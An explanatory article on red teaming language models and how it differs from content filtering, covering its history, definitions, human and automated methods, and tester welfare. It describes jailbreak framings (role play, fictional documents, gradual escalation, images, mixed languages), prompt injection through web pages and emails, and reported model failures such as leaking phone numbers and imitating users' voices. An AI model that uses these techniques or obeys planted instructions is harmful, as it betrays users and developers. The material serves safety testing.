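# Red Teaming Language Models and How It Differs from Content Filtering

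## What are red teaming and content filtering?

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it break its rules, to find and report the failures. A content filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It scores the requests people send to a model, or the answers the model gives back, and blocks or reroutes some of them. Red teaming is a test with a start and an end, while a filter is part of the product and runs continuously. Newcomers tend to confuse the two because developers use both against misuse and red teams often attack filters.

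A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The text it receives is called the prompt, which contains what the user typed, usually along with instructions from the developer and sometimes documents or web pages. The model answers by continuing the prompt, one small piece at a time. Its training text covers fraud and computer break-ins as well as cooking, so without further work it may help with any of them. Developers therefore write a policy, which sets out what the system may and may not do. They then put the model through refusal training, which uses many examples of forbidden requests to train it to usually decline similar ones.

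Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse forbidden requests, but does not give it explicit rules to consult. The model will usually refuse a forbidden request in familiar wording, but may fail to refuse the same request in unusual wording. Much red teaming exploits this weakness, which is also a large part of the reason for adding filters.

### One request, from the keyboard to the log

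In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) asked testers to make chatbots reveal television plot twists and endings, as a harmless stand-in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Suppose a company runs such a chatbot under a no-spoilers policy, and a user asks how a series ends.

The request first reaches an input filter, a classifier that scores how likely the text is to be a request for spoilers. If the score passes a limit the company has set, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never receives the question. Otherwise the request goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse requests for spoilers but may still write an answer. An output filter then checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing, and can cut it off. This catches cases that an input filter can't. For example, a question about what to know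 before the last episode looks innocent, but the answer may give away the ending. The system also stores the exchange in a log. Hours or weeks later, too late to block the answer, staff or another program may search the logs for users who keep trying, and suspend accounts or adjust the filters.

Some products have no input filter, and others run one classifier over the request and answer together. A small company may rely on whatever refusal training came with the model it rents.

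A red team can attack at any of these points, and the choice affects what its results mean. Testers who work on the bare model face only its refusal training, or not even that if they get an early version. If they work on the whole system, an attack has to get past every layer. *What is red teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how Microsoft did both with GPT-4. First, more than 20 specialists probed the raw model with none of Microsoft's own mitigations in place. Later, more than 50 attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to integrate GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the mitigations switched on. They found risks beyond those already listed for the raw model, because some failures appear only once the model is part of a particular product.

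Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2023, according to the same brief. It gave biosecurity experts a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public product, and taught them how to get past the model's refusals. This is a sensible way to learn what the model can do, but it is much less informative about what a member of the public could have got out of the product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes these two aims, using "maximal capability evaluations" for tests before safeguards are added and "safeguard evaluations" for tests afterward. Bare-model results matter most where an attacker can get the model by itself, as with open-weight models, whose developers publish their internal parameters. Anyone who downloads one can run it with no filter or log.

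### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose the television chatbot refuses to reveal who dies in the finale, so the user asks for the obituary page of the fictional town's newspaper, dated the day after the last episode. If the page reveals the death, that's a jailbreak, because the user got the same forbidden content by changing only the framing of the request.

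A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The obituary trick is not universal if it only reveals deaths in a single series. It would come closer if the same newspaper framing also revealed weddings, betrayals and villains' identities in every programme the chatbot knows. Studies set different thresholds for how wide the range must be. "Universal" also has a related meaning, and an attack could be universal in one sense but not the other. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, uses the word for families of attacks that often carried over from one scenario or model to another.

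In a prompt injection, the attack is in material that the model reads, and the user may be innocent. For example, a user asks a chatbot to summarise a fan page. The page's owner has hidden a line in it telling any AI system to include the ending of the series in its summary. The chatbot complies and reveals the ending to a user who wanted no spoilers. The risks are greater with AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. CAISI warns that instructions planted in emails, websites or code repositories can lead an agent to leak its user's private data or to download and run malicious code. An input filter that checks only what the user typed would miss these instructions.

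### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and says the red referred to the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) traces the colour to the standard map symbols of NATO and the US forces. The accounts differ on the colour, but in each one an organisation assigns some of its own people to play the enemy, because planners are bad at seeing the flaws in their own plans.

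During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran such simulations for the US government. Majumdar and colleagues write that the National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified computer systems. In the 1990s, specialists hired for similar work were called "tiger teams". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the method spread through government agencies and companies, and its scope widened from software to include physical security and whether callers could deceive employees.

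*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red teaming to AI, starting with AI-enabled hacking and attacks on machine-learning systems. Researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind published the founding experiments on language models in 2022. Anthropic used human attackers, while DeepMind had a model write the attacks. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared that November. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

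Security red teams try to break into a system, whereas chatbot red teams mostly try to make the chatbot give bad answers. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers provoking hateful or false answers before ordinary users do, some of whom would do so by accident. Majumdar and colleagues think the field lost something when it adapted red teaming to AI. Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly test a model they have already built, and nobody on the team gets to ask whether to build it. They would extend red teaming over seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. Their criticism is historically fair, but their proposal would turn a test into something closer to corporate governance, and the team would still need someone to try to break the chatbot.

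### From word lists to classifiers

Early online services filtered content by comparing what users typed with a list of banned words. This method takes little computation, but it misses misspelled insults and blocks harmless text that happens to contain a banned word. In 1996, for example, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts.

Social media made the problem far larger, and companies hired moderators to review reported posts, at first with very little guidance. Gillespie and colleagues recall the early rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down". Written policies later replaced gut feeling. These policies influenced AI, since the categories that AI developers now worry about (hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm, child abuse, terrorism) are strikingly close to the ones moderators used.

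Human moderators could not keep up with the volume, so platforms also trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. A well-known one is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017 to score how toxic a comment is. Language-model researchers soon began using it to test models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early and influential case, RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 prompts taken from web text that drew toxic continuations from models, with Perspective supplying the toxicity scores. The same classifier can score answers in a test or block them in a product, and it has the same blind spots in both uses. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues caution that automatic toxicity scores hide how much the recognition of harm depends on culture and context. Today's filters for language models developed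 from these classifiers, though many are themselves language models.

### What counts as red teaming?

The AI field borrowed the term "red teaming" without agreeing on what it covers. The Frontier Model Forum defined it in October 2023 as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. It wanted testers to examine data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's outputs.

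The same month, the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) described red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually done under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that under this wording, red teaming need not involve an attack or concern security. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) faulted the order for not specifying which behaviours a red team should look for or how it should organise the search.

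President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still uses the first sentence of the order's definition. The entry omits the sentence about adversarial methods, which makes it broader than the original. Read literally, it would include ordinary quality checks done with the developer present.

NIST also has a much narrower definition. For the pilot with the television spoilers, it defined red teaming as a test of whether an application keeps to its guardrails under adversarial prompting or stress testing "by human testers". That wording would exclude attacks that a program writes by itself, although the Frontier Model Forum's brief includes them among its examples of red teaming. NIST also counts a guardrail as violated when the application withholds something permitted, so a tester can succeed by getting the chatbot to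 refuse a harmless question, such as what else the lead actor has appeared in. The other definitions do not mention overblocking.

In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, give a fourth definition of red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation". This would rule out Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, since Microsoft's own staff did it.

The definitions disagree on whether red teaming requires an attack, whether a human has to carry it out, and whether that person has to be an outsider. A company that says it has red-teamed a model could mean almost any combination of these. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators that a requirement to red-team will be open to wide interpretation unless they define the term first. Recent usage seems to be settling on the attack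 as the essential part. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and accepts that a program can do some of it. That seems right, because without the attack "red teaming" would just mean testing.

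### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can rerun it later or on another model and compare the results. Red teamers give up that comparability so they can adapt, trying another approach when one fails and following up anything that looks promising. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* justifies this choice on the grounds that a developer can patch a model against the published prompts, so a full score on a security benchmark does not show that the model is secure, though a poor score does reveal weaknesses. A single failure in red teaming proves that the failure is possible, but red teaming is a poor way to measure how often it happens.

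In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 adaptive attackers made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and found at least one attack that worked against every model. But attackers do not always find more faults than a list of pre-defined prompts does. In NIST's 2025 pilot, a meal-planning application received a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on pre-defined prompts and 3.39 under red teaming, while a travel planner scored 0.72 on pre-defined prompts and 2.88 under red teaming. This is thin evidence because the pilot had a single application per task, but it suggests that the two methods find different faults.

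Red teaming also overlaps with benchmarking. Once a red team has recorded an attack that worked, others can store it and run it against the next model as a benchmark item. NVIDIA does this with garak, its open-source testing tool.

Penetration testing comes from computer security. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors trying to defeat the security features of a system, typically under specific constraints. The test usually covers an agreed target, such as one application or network, and produces a list of its vulnerabilities. NIST's entry for *red team* describes a group that imitates a potential adversary against a whole organisation and shows the defenders what works. The team can choose its own route, and the exercise also tests whether anyone notices.

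A tester who exploits a flaw in a chatbot's web server to read other customers' conversations is doing penetration testing, and the flaw would be serious even if the model never wrote anything forbidden. The tester with the obituary page used only the chat box, as the company intended. NVIDIA makes the same distinction within red teaming. Security red teaming covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, including prompt injections that violate them, and needs people with a security background. Content-based red teaming covers what the model writes, and typically needs ethicists, lawyers or other specialists to judge how much a finding matters.

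## What does a human red team do?

Before the attacks begin, the organisers of a human red-team exercise write down which failures worry them, choose testers and decide which version of the system the testers will get. The testers then attack it, record what happened and pass the results on for grading. Two papers from inside AI companies describe this work in some detail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI uses outside experts, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's in-house team.

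### From threat model to report

The organisers first write a threat model, which states who might attack, with what skills and access, and why. Ahmad and colleagues write that each area of testing should ideally start from a question such as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Microsoft's team fills in a template that names the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness those methods exploit and the impact. For an assistant that summarises email, the actor might be a scammer who sends a message with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are reading. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

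The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when such a user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

Microsoft's team starts with impact, the last item in the template, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This keeps testers from spending weeks on an attack with no consequences. The model's abilities narrow the search further. Larger models can often read base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A small model that can't read base64 can't follow those instructions, so there is no point testing it for this attack. The intended use matters too, because a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with short stories.

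The threat model largely determines who should do the testing. For the television chatbot with the no-spoilers policy, the threats might include a prankster who plants endings on fan pages, which calls for a tester who understands prompt injection. They might also include a viewer who asks an innocent question and is told the ending, a part that a fan of the series would play better. OpenAI made similar choices on a larger scale. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it looked more for experience with visual misinformation and bias.

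The organisers then decide which version of the system to test and how testers will access it. Testing the bare model early leaves time to change its training, but an early version is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and the findings can be obsolete by launch. A later version with filters may still lack the monitoring and account suspensions that users will face. Only the released product has all of these safeguards, but by then the public can already use it. Testers may work through the ordinary product, a programming interface that lets them send prompts in bulk, or a special platform that shows several answers side by side.

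Organisers decide how much to tell testers based on what they want to learn. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, and sets the topics and threat models in advance when it wants more structured results.

During the attack, testers keep records that others can use. OpenAI commonly asks for either the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Microsoft's template includes the steps to reproduce the attack. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so when Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

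Graders then decide whether each answer broke the policy, and sometimes discover that no policy covers it. Microsoft's team found that language models can grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team has turned to specialists. Finally, the red team reports its findings. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to develop the fixes.

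### After a refusal

Suppose a tester asks the television chatbot who dies in the finale, and it refuses. Particular words, the topic or the apparent purpose of the question could have caused the refusal, so the tester changes one of these and tries again. If the chatbot also refuses to say which actors appear in the finale, it is probably reacting to the topic, and the tester has found a case of overblocking. If it answers, the tester can ask about details gradually closer to the ending to see where the refusals begin.

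Testers can also change how they frame a request. According to the organisers' summary of the 2023 DEF CON contest, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), asking a model to play a role or write a story worked well. Speaking with authority on a subject also worked well, and could lead the model to agree with a false claim.

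Red teamers can also build up to a request gradually. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study found that a model might refuse an openly dangerous request but answer in detail after a longer conversation that hid the purpose. Another researcher found that mixing several languages in one sentence was a good test, even for a model that was safe in a single language.

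Sometimes the tester sends the same request in a different form. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they placed the same kind of instructions on an image. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training.

Red teamers can do this work without advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques, especially in combination, often work as well as attacks that use a model's internal parameters to calculate which input will produce a chosen output, and sometimes better. Those attacks take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. In one operation, the testers used planted instructions to find out what code an application could run, got it to write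 a script using that code, and then extracted private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

A tester who never gets past the refusals has shown only that those attempts failed. Microsoft's red team assumes that an attacker with enough resources can break any system, so it aims to make an attack take more resources than it is worth.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported Anthropic's first large human red-teaming experiment. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers made 38,961 attacks on research models of three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters).

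Each model size came in four types. The plain model was given only one example conversation. The prompted model was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the model wrote 16 answers and the worker saw only the two that a second model ranked most harmless. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that the ranking model would score highly.

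The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. They wrote a short plan, then tried in conversation to get the assistant to say something harmful. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic let them decide what "harmful" meant. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks because the workers' choices between its answers became the training data for the ranking model.

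The workers reported succeeding about 35% of the time. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though they tended to stay harmless by giving evasive answers. The 14 examples made no discernible difference to the workers' success. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same method had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed prompts, which they suspected were less adversarial than a person in conversation. This is a good argument for human red teaming, since a safeguard that looked effective on a benchmark did little against people who could adapt.

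The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. This result appears in the harmlessness scores from the ranking model, but the workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size. The scores also favor RLHF models, which were rewarded in training for scoring well. The abstract gives the trend without mentioning the workers' ratings. The finding may still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests.

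The workers and other reviewers agreed only modestly on how successful the attacks were. The researchers took 1,000 of the conversations, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model, and had three other people rate each one. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They called this "poor to fair agreement", so a success rate from this experiment depends a good deal on who did the rating.

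About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some kept reusing the same template with different insults. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code. In informal attacks, Anthropic staff got the RLHF model to misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the published data. The researchers didn't know whether workers who asked about bombs or drugs could tell if the answers were correct.

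### What has changed since 2022

The workers in 2022 attacked an assistant that could only exchange text. According to Microsoft's team, the shift to connected products began with Bing Chat in February 2023. Since then, developers have linked models to databases and tools, and some models act on the user's behalf, so testers have to examine what a system can do as well as what it writes. Attackers can also use image and audio inputs.

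Red teaming also takes more skill than it used to. Ahmad and colleagues warned in November 2024 that stronger safeguards may take more effort to break, and that as models reason better in specialised fields, people need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A crowdworker can recognise an insult, but is unlikely to know whether a laboratory protocol would work. Developers still need people without special training, because most users have none, but those people can no longer do all the grading.

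Microsoft's team also gave up fully manual testing as the number of products grew. It built PyRIT, an open-source tool that can generate prompts, run attacks and score answers. People still decide which risks matter and design the attacks on whole systems.

### Staff, outside experts, crowds and prize hunters

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. An in-house team can start early, when confidentiality or legal concerns might keep outsiders away, and can examine parts of a product that a chatbot user never sees. For example, in an AI service for processing videos, Microsoft's team found an outdated component that let an attacker use a specially made file to reach internal resources.

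An in-house team is weaker on subjects and cultures its members don't know. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. But all four are widely used, and the team said it needed to investigate languages with less training text. In-house testers also work for the company whose product they are testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to the team they describe, and they don't estimate how many faults it misses.

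Outside experts know things the developer doesn't, and they are somewhat independent of it. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Other testers got DALL-E to produce sexual images by describing things that look similar to what the safeguards blocked. Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The voice imitation is the most impressive of these discoveries because a developer is unlikely to write a benchmark for a failure nobody has thought of.

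This independence is only partial, since OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test. The experts may also disagree with the company about which behaviour is acceptable. Their work is expensive, and the developer may soon change the version they tested. Early access also creates a less obvious problem, according to Ahmad and colleagues, because it gives testers with research or business interests an advantage over their competitors. Experts who probe a product uninvited avoid some of these ties to the company but may lack legal protection.

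Public events bring in many more people. The 2023 challenge at DEF CON drew 2,244 participants, who held over 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied the models. The topics included cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. The organisers found that the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. People tell a chatbot about themselves and what they prefer, and this can push it towards the answer they want to hear. A small team of security specialists could easily miss this, because they don't use a chatbot the way most people do.

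The event was much less suited to slow or difficult attacks. According to the newsletter item *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task if they tried them all. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because the data didn't identify which company's model had produced an answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra safeguards. The organisers reasonably defended the mixture as representative of what was on the market, but it makes the overall results hard to interpret.

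Later events have had narrower aims. The follow-up at DEF CON asked for major flaws in a language model, not just isolated jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, started a series in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the latest round had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether applications leaked data. These events are much smaller than DEF CON's, but a Thai speaker may notice a stereotype that a large crowd in Las Vegas would overlook.

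A standing paid community keeps skilled attackers available between events. Gray Swan, a security company, runs one called the Arena, where attackers compete for prizes. In a challenge on AI agents it held with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour many times. Every model also failed against at least one attack in the competition that CAISI analysed. Competitions like these are a good way to show that a determined person can get past a model's safeguards.

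Contestants who win money by triggering listed behaviours have little reason to report an unlisted one, or to notice that a system treats distressed users badly. The same applies to bounties that developers offer for getting past their filters. Gray Swan is also describing its own contest, and its success rates come from expert attackers who kept trying, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see a failure. Contests can also produce far too many results for people to check. One organiser of jailbreaking challenges told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a single competition had produced more than two million interactions.

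A developer that can afford only one of these should choose according to its main worry. A company whose chatbot can open customer files needs security specialists who know the whole system, while one launching in a new country would learn more from people who live there.

### What practitioners think they are doing

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused sets of attack prompts for red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and three worked in industry, so the findings apply more to researchers than to company red teams. However, other people use researchers' prompt sets to test and train their own models.

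Twenty of the participants saw red teaming as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is practically infinite, so they tried to cover as many kinds as they could and to find ones that worked. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as detecting bad content, where someone defines harm in advance and then labels the answers. The two groups are likely to miss different things. A searcher can collect thousands of successful prompts that are nearly the same, which worried several participants. Someone who starts with fixed labels may not notice a kind of harm the labels leave out.

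Nineteen participants worked only with single prompts, although some recognised that a model may stop refusing later in a conversation. This is a serious gap because people normally use chatbots in conversation. It also makes many published prompt sets a poor substitute for a persistent human tester.

People who reused existing prompt sets mostly adopted someone else's idea of harm. Others decided more openly what to count as harm. One participant concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who studied stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Such choices are unavoidable, but someone who later uses the prompts to test a chatbot in Korea may not know about them.

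Legal and cultural differences also caused difficulties. A participant working abroad struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would damage his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on. Several participants said that specialists from other fields could help with such judgements, but none had red teamed with anyone outside computer science. Microsoft, by contrast, was consulting experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how its testers should examine a chatbot's answers to people in distress.

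### The psychological cost

Testers may spend hours producing and reading descriptions of violence, abuse or racism. Content moderators also see such material, but they review what other people have posted, while testers have to think it up and keep prompting the model until it produces it. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt the language of white supremacists. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor" and argues that it carries psychological risks beyond those of moderation.

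In interviews and press accounts, testers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had both done the work, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that it takes "a deep emotional toll". These accounts show that some testers suffer, but they don't establish how many.

Pendse and colleagues also cite evidence from other occupations. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even when researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. But red teamers harm nobody, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when they could only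 exchange text with her, which is how most testers deal with a chatbot. This evidence makes lasting harm plausible for some testers but doesn't show that it is common.

The results of Anthropic's 2022 experiment were more positive. Anthropic surveyed the people who reviewed the attacks, since reviewing seemed the riskier task, and received 49 responses from 15 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 1.73 for feeling attentive. The attackers also reported enjoying their work. But the survey was optional and the answers came in irregularly, so anyone who found the work distressing could have skipped the survey or quit. The workers also chose how much to do, unlike an employee whose job is to test a model for child abuse material.

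To limit the stress of the work, Anthropic warned people about the content beforehand and let the attackers choose their own topics. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour and had no quota, because specialists Anthropic consulted had warned that quotas add to the stress. They also shared a chat channel with each other and the researchers. OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and Microsoft wants its testers to be able to step away when they need to.

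These precautions are sensible and most are cheap, but it is unclear whether they work, because none of these companies reports comparing testers who had them with testers who did not. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run with the crowdworkers who already do this work, for instance by giving only some of them previews and asking everyone how they feel several weeks later.

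The specialists Anthropic consulted stressed the value of talking to colleagues, but confidentiality makes this precaution harder to provide. Some companies forbid testers to discuss what they find, partly because a published jailbreak can help attackers. Testers in a large team can still talk to each other, but an outside expert working alone under a confidentiality agreement may have nobody to talk to.

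## How do models red-team other models?

In automated red teaming, a program does most of a human tester's work. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores the answer. The program can repeat this loop thousands of times overnight and run it again whenever the developer changes the target. People still choose which rule to test and define what counts as breaking it.

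### One round with a shop assistant

Suppose an online shop's assistant must never promise a refund, because only the returns department can approve one. The developer instructs the attacker to get such a promise from the assistant, and the judge to score each answer from 0 to 1 by how clearly it promises a refund.

The attacker first asks for a refund on a broken kettle. The assistant offers to pass the complaint on, and the judge scores this answer 0.05. The attacker then asks for a draft of the email the shop sends customers after accepting a return. The assistant writes that £30 will be back in the customer's account by Friday, and the judge scores this 0.9. The program stores the prompt, answer and score for a person to check. That person might object that a draft is not a promise, in which case the developer needs to reword the judge's instructions.

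Programs use the scores in different ways. The simplest keep a list of the prompts that worked. Others show the attacker its earlier attempts and their results so that it can revise them, much as a human tester would. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's parameters, which makes it more likely to write prompts like the one about the email.

### What the attacker maximises

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to increase. A typical objective for an attacker is:

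$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(y) + \lambda N(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\right]$$

Here π is the attacker, x is the prompt it writes and y is the target's answer. The formula uses the expected value 𝔼, the average over many rounds, because both models can write something different each time. R(y) is the judge's score. N(x) is a diversity reward, which is higher when the prompt is less like earlier ones.

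The last term penalizes the attacker for drifting from natural language. It measures how far the attacker's word choices have moved from those of π_ref, a copy of the attacker from before this training. The copy writes ordinary sentences, so the penalty discourages gibberish that happens to trigger bad outputs from the target. The developer sets λ and β to weight diversity and natural language relative to success.

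Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, and the attacker has two prompts for the shop assistant. One is a near-copy of the email request, with a judge score of 0.9, a novelty of 0.1 and a drift of 0.2, for a total of 0.93. The other asks the assistant to play a shopkeeper in a comedy sketch. It has a lower judge score of 0.7, but its novelty is 0.8 and its drift is the same, so its total is 1.08 and training favours it. Without the novelty term, the near-copy would score higher, at 0.88 against 0.68.

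### DeepMind's experiment of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reported DeepMind's first experiment with this loop. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the attacks. A smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. The researchers had trained it on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

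"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compared four ways of generating questions with the attacker. In zero-shot generation, the attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a yield of 3.7%. Few-shot generation added five of the questions to the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and this raised the yield with little loss of variety. Supervised learning trained the attacker on the successful questions, which gave a similar yield but less variety.

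Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies most often, with over 40% of questions succeeding under the weakest drift penalty. But 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, and training reinforced that question.

Even a 3.7% yield was useful because the failures were varied enough to point to their causes. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training text. The researchers also searched the replies to the same half a million questions for passages copied from the training text and found 1,709. When they had the attacker write questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some were real hospital or personal numbers that the chatbot gave as its own.

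*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains why reinforcement learning makes an attacker's prompts less varied. Training makes successful prompts more likely, so once the attacker has found a few, it writes them more and more often. Perez and colleagues' objective had no novelty term, so it didn't reward the attacker for finding others. A stronger drift penalty preserves more variety by keeping the attacker close to the original model, but that model may not be much good at attacking. The thousandth question about invisibility is almost useless to the developer because it reveals the same fault as the first.

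### Getting the variety back

Hong and colleagues added two novelty rewards, one that falls when a prompt shares sequences of words with earlier prompts and one that falls when it is close to them in meaning. They also gave the attacker a small bonus for less predictable wording. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the new attacker found more failures, and more varied ones, than ordinary reinforcement learning did, probably because exploring led it to prompts it would otherwise have missed. Making the attacker's wording more random helped much less on its own.

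*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid to show the developer which kinds of attack are missing, which a novelty reward doesn't do. One side lists ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

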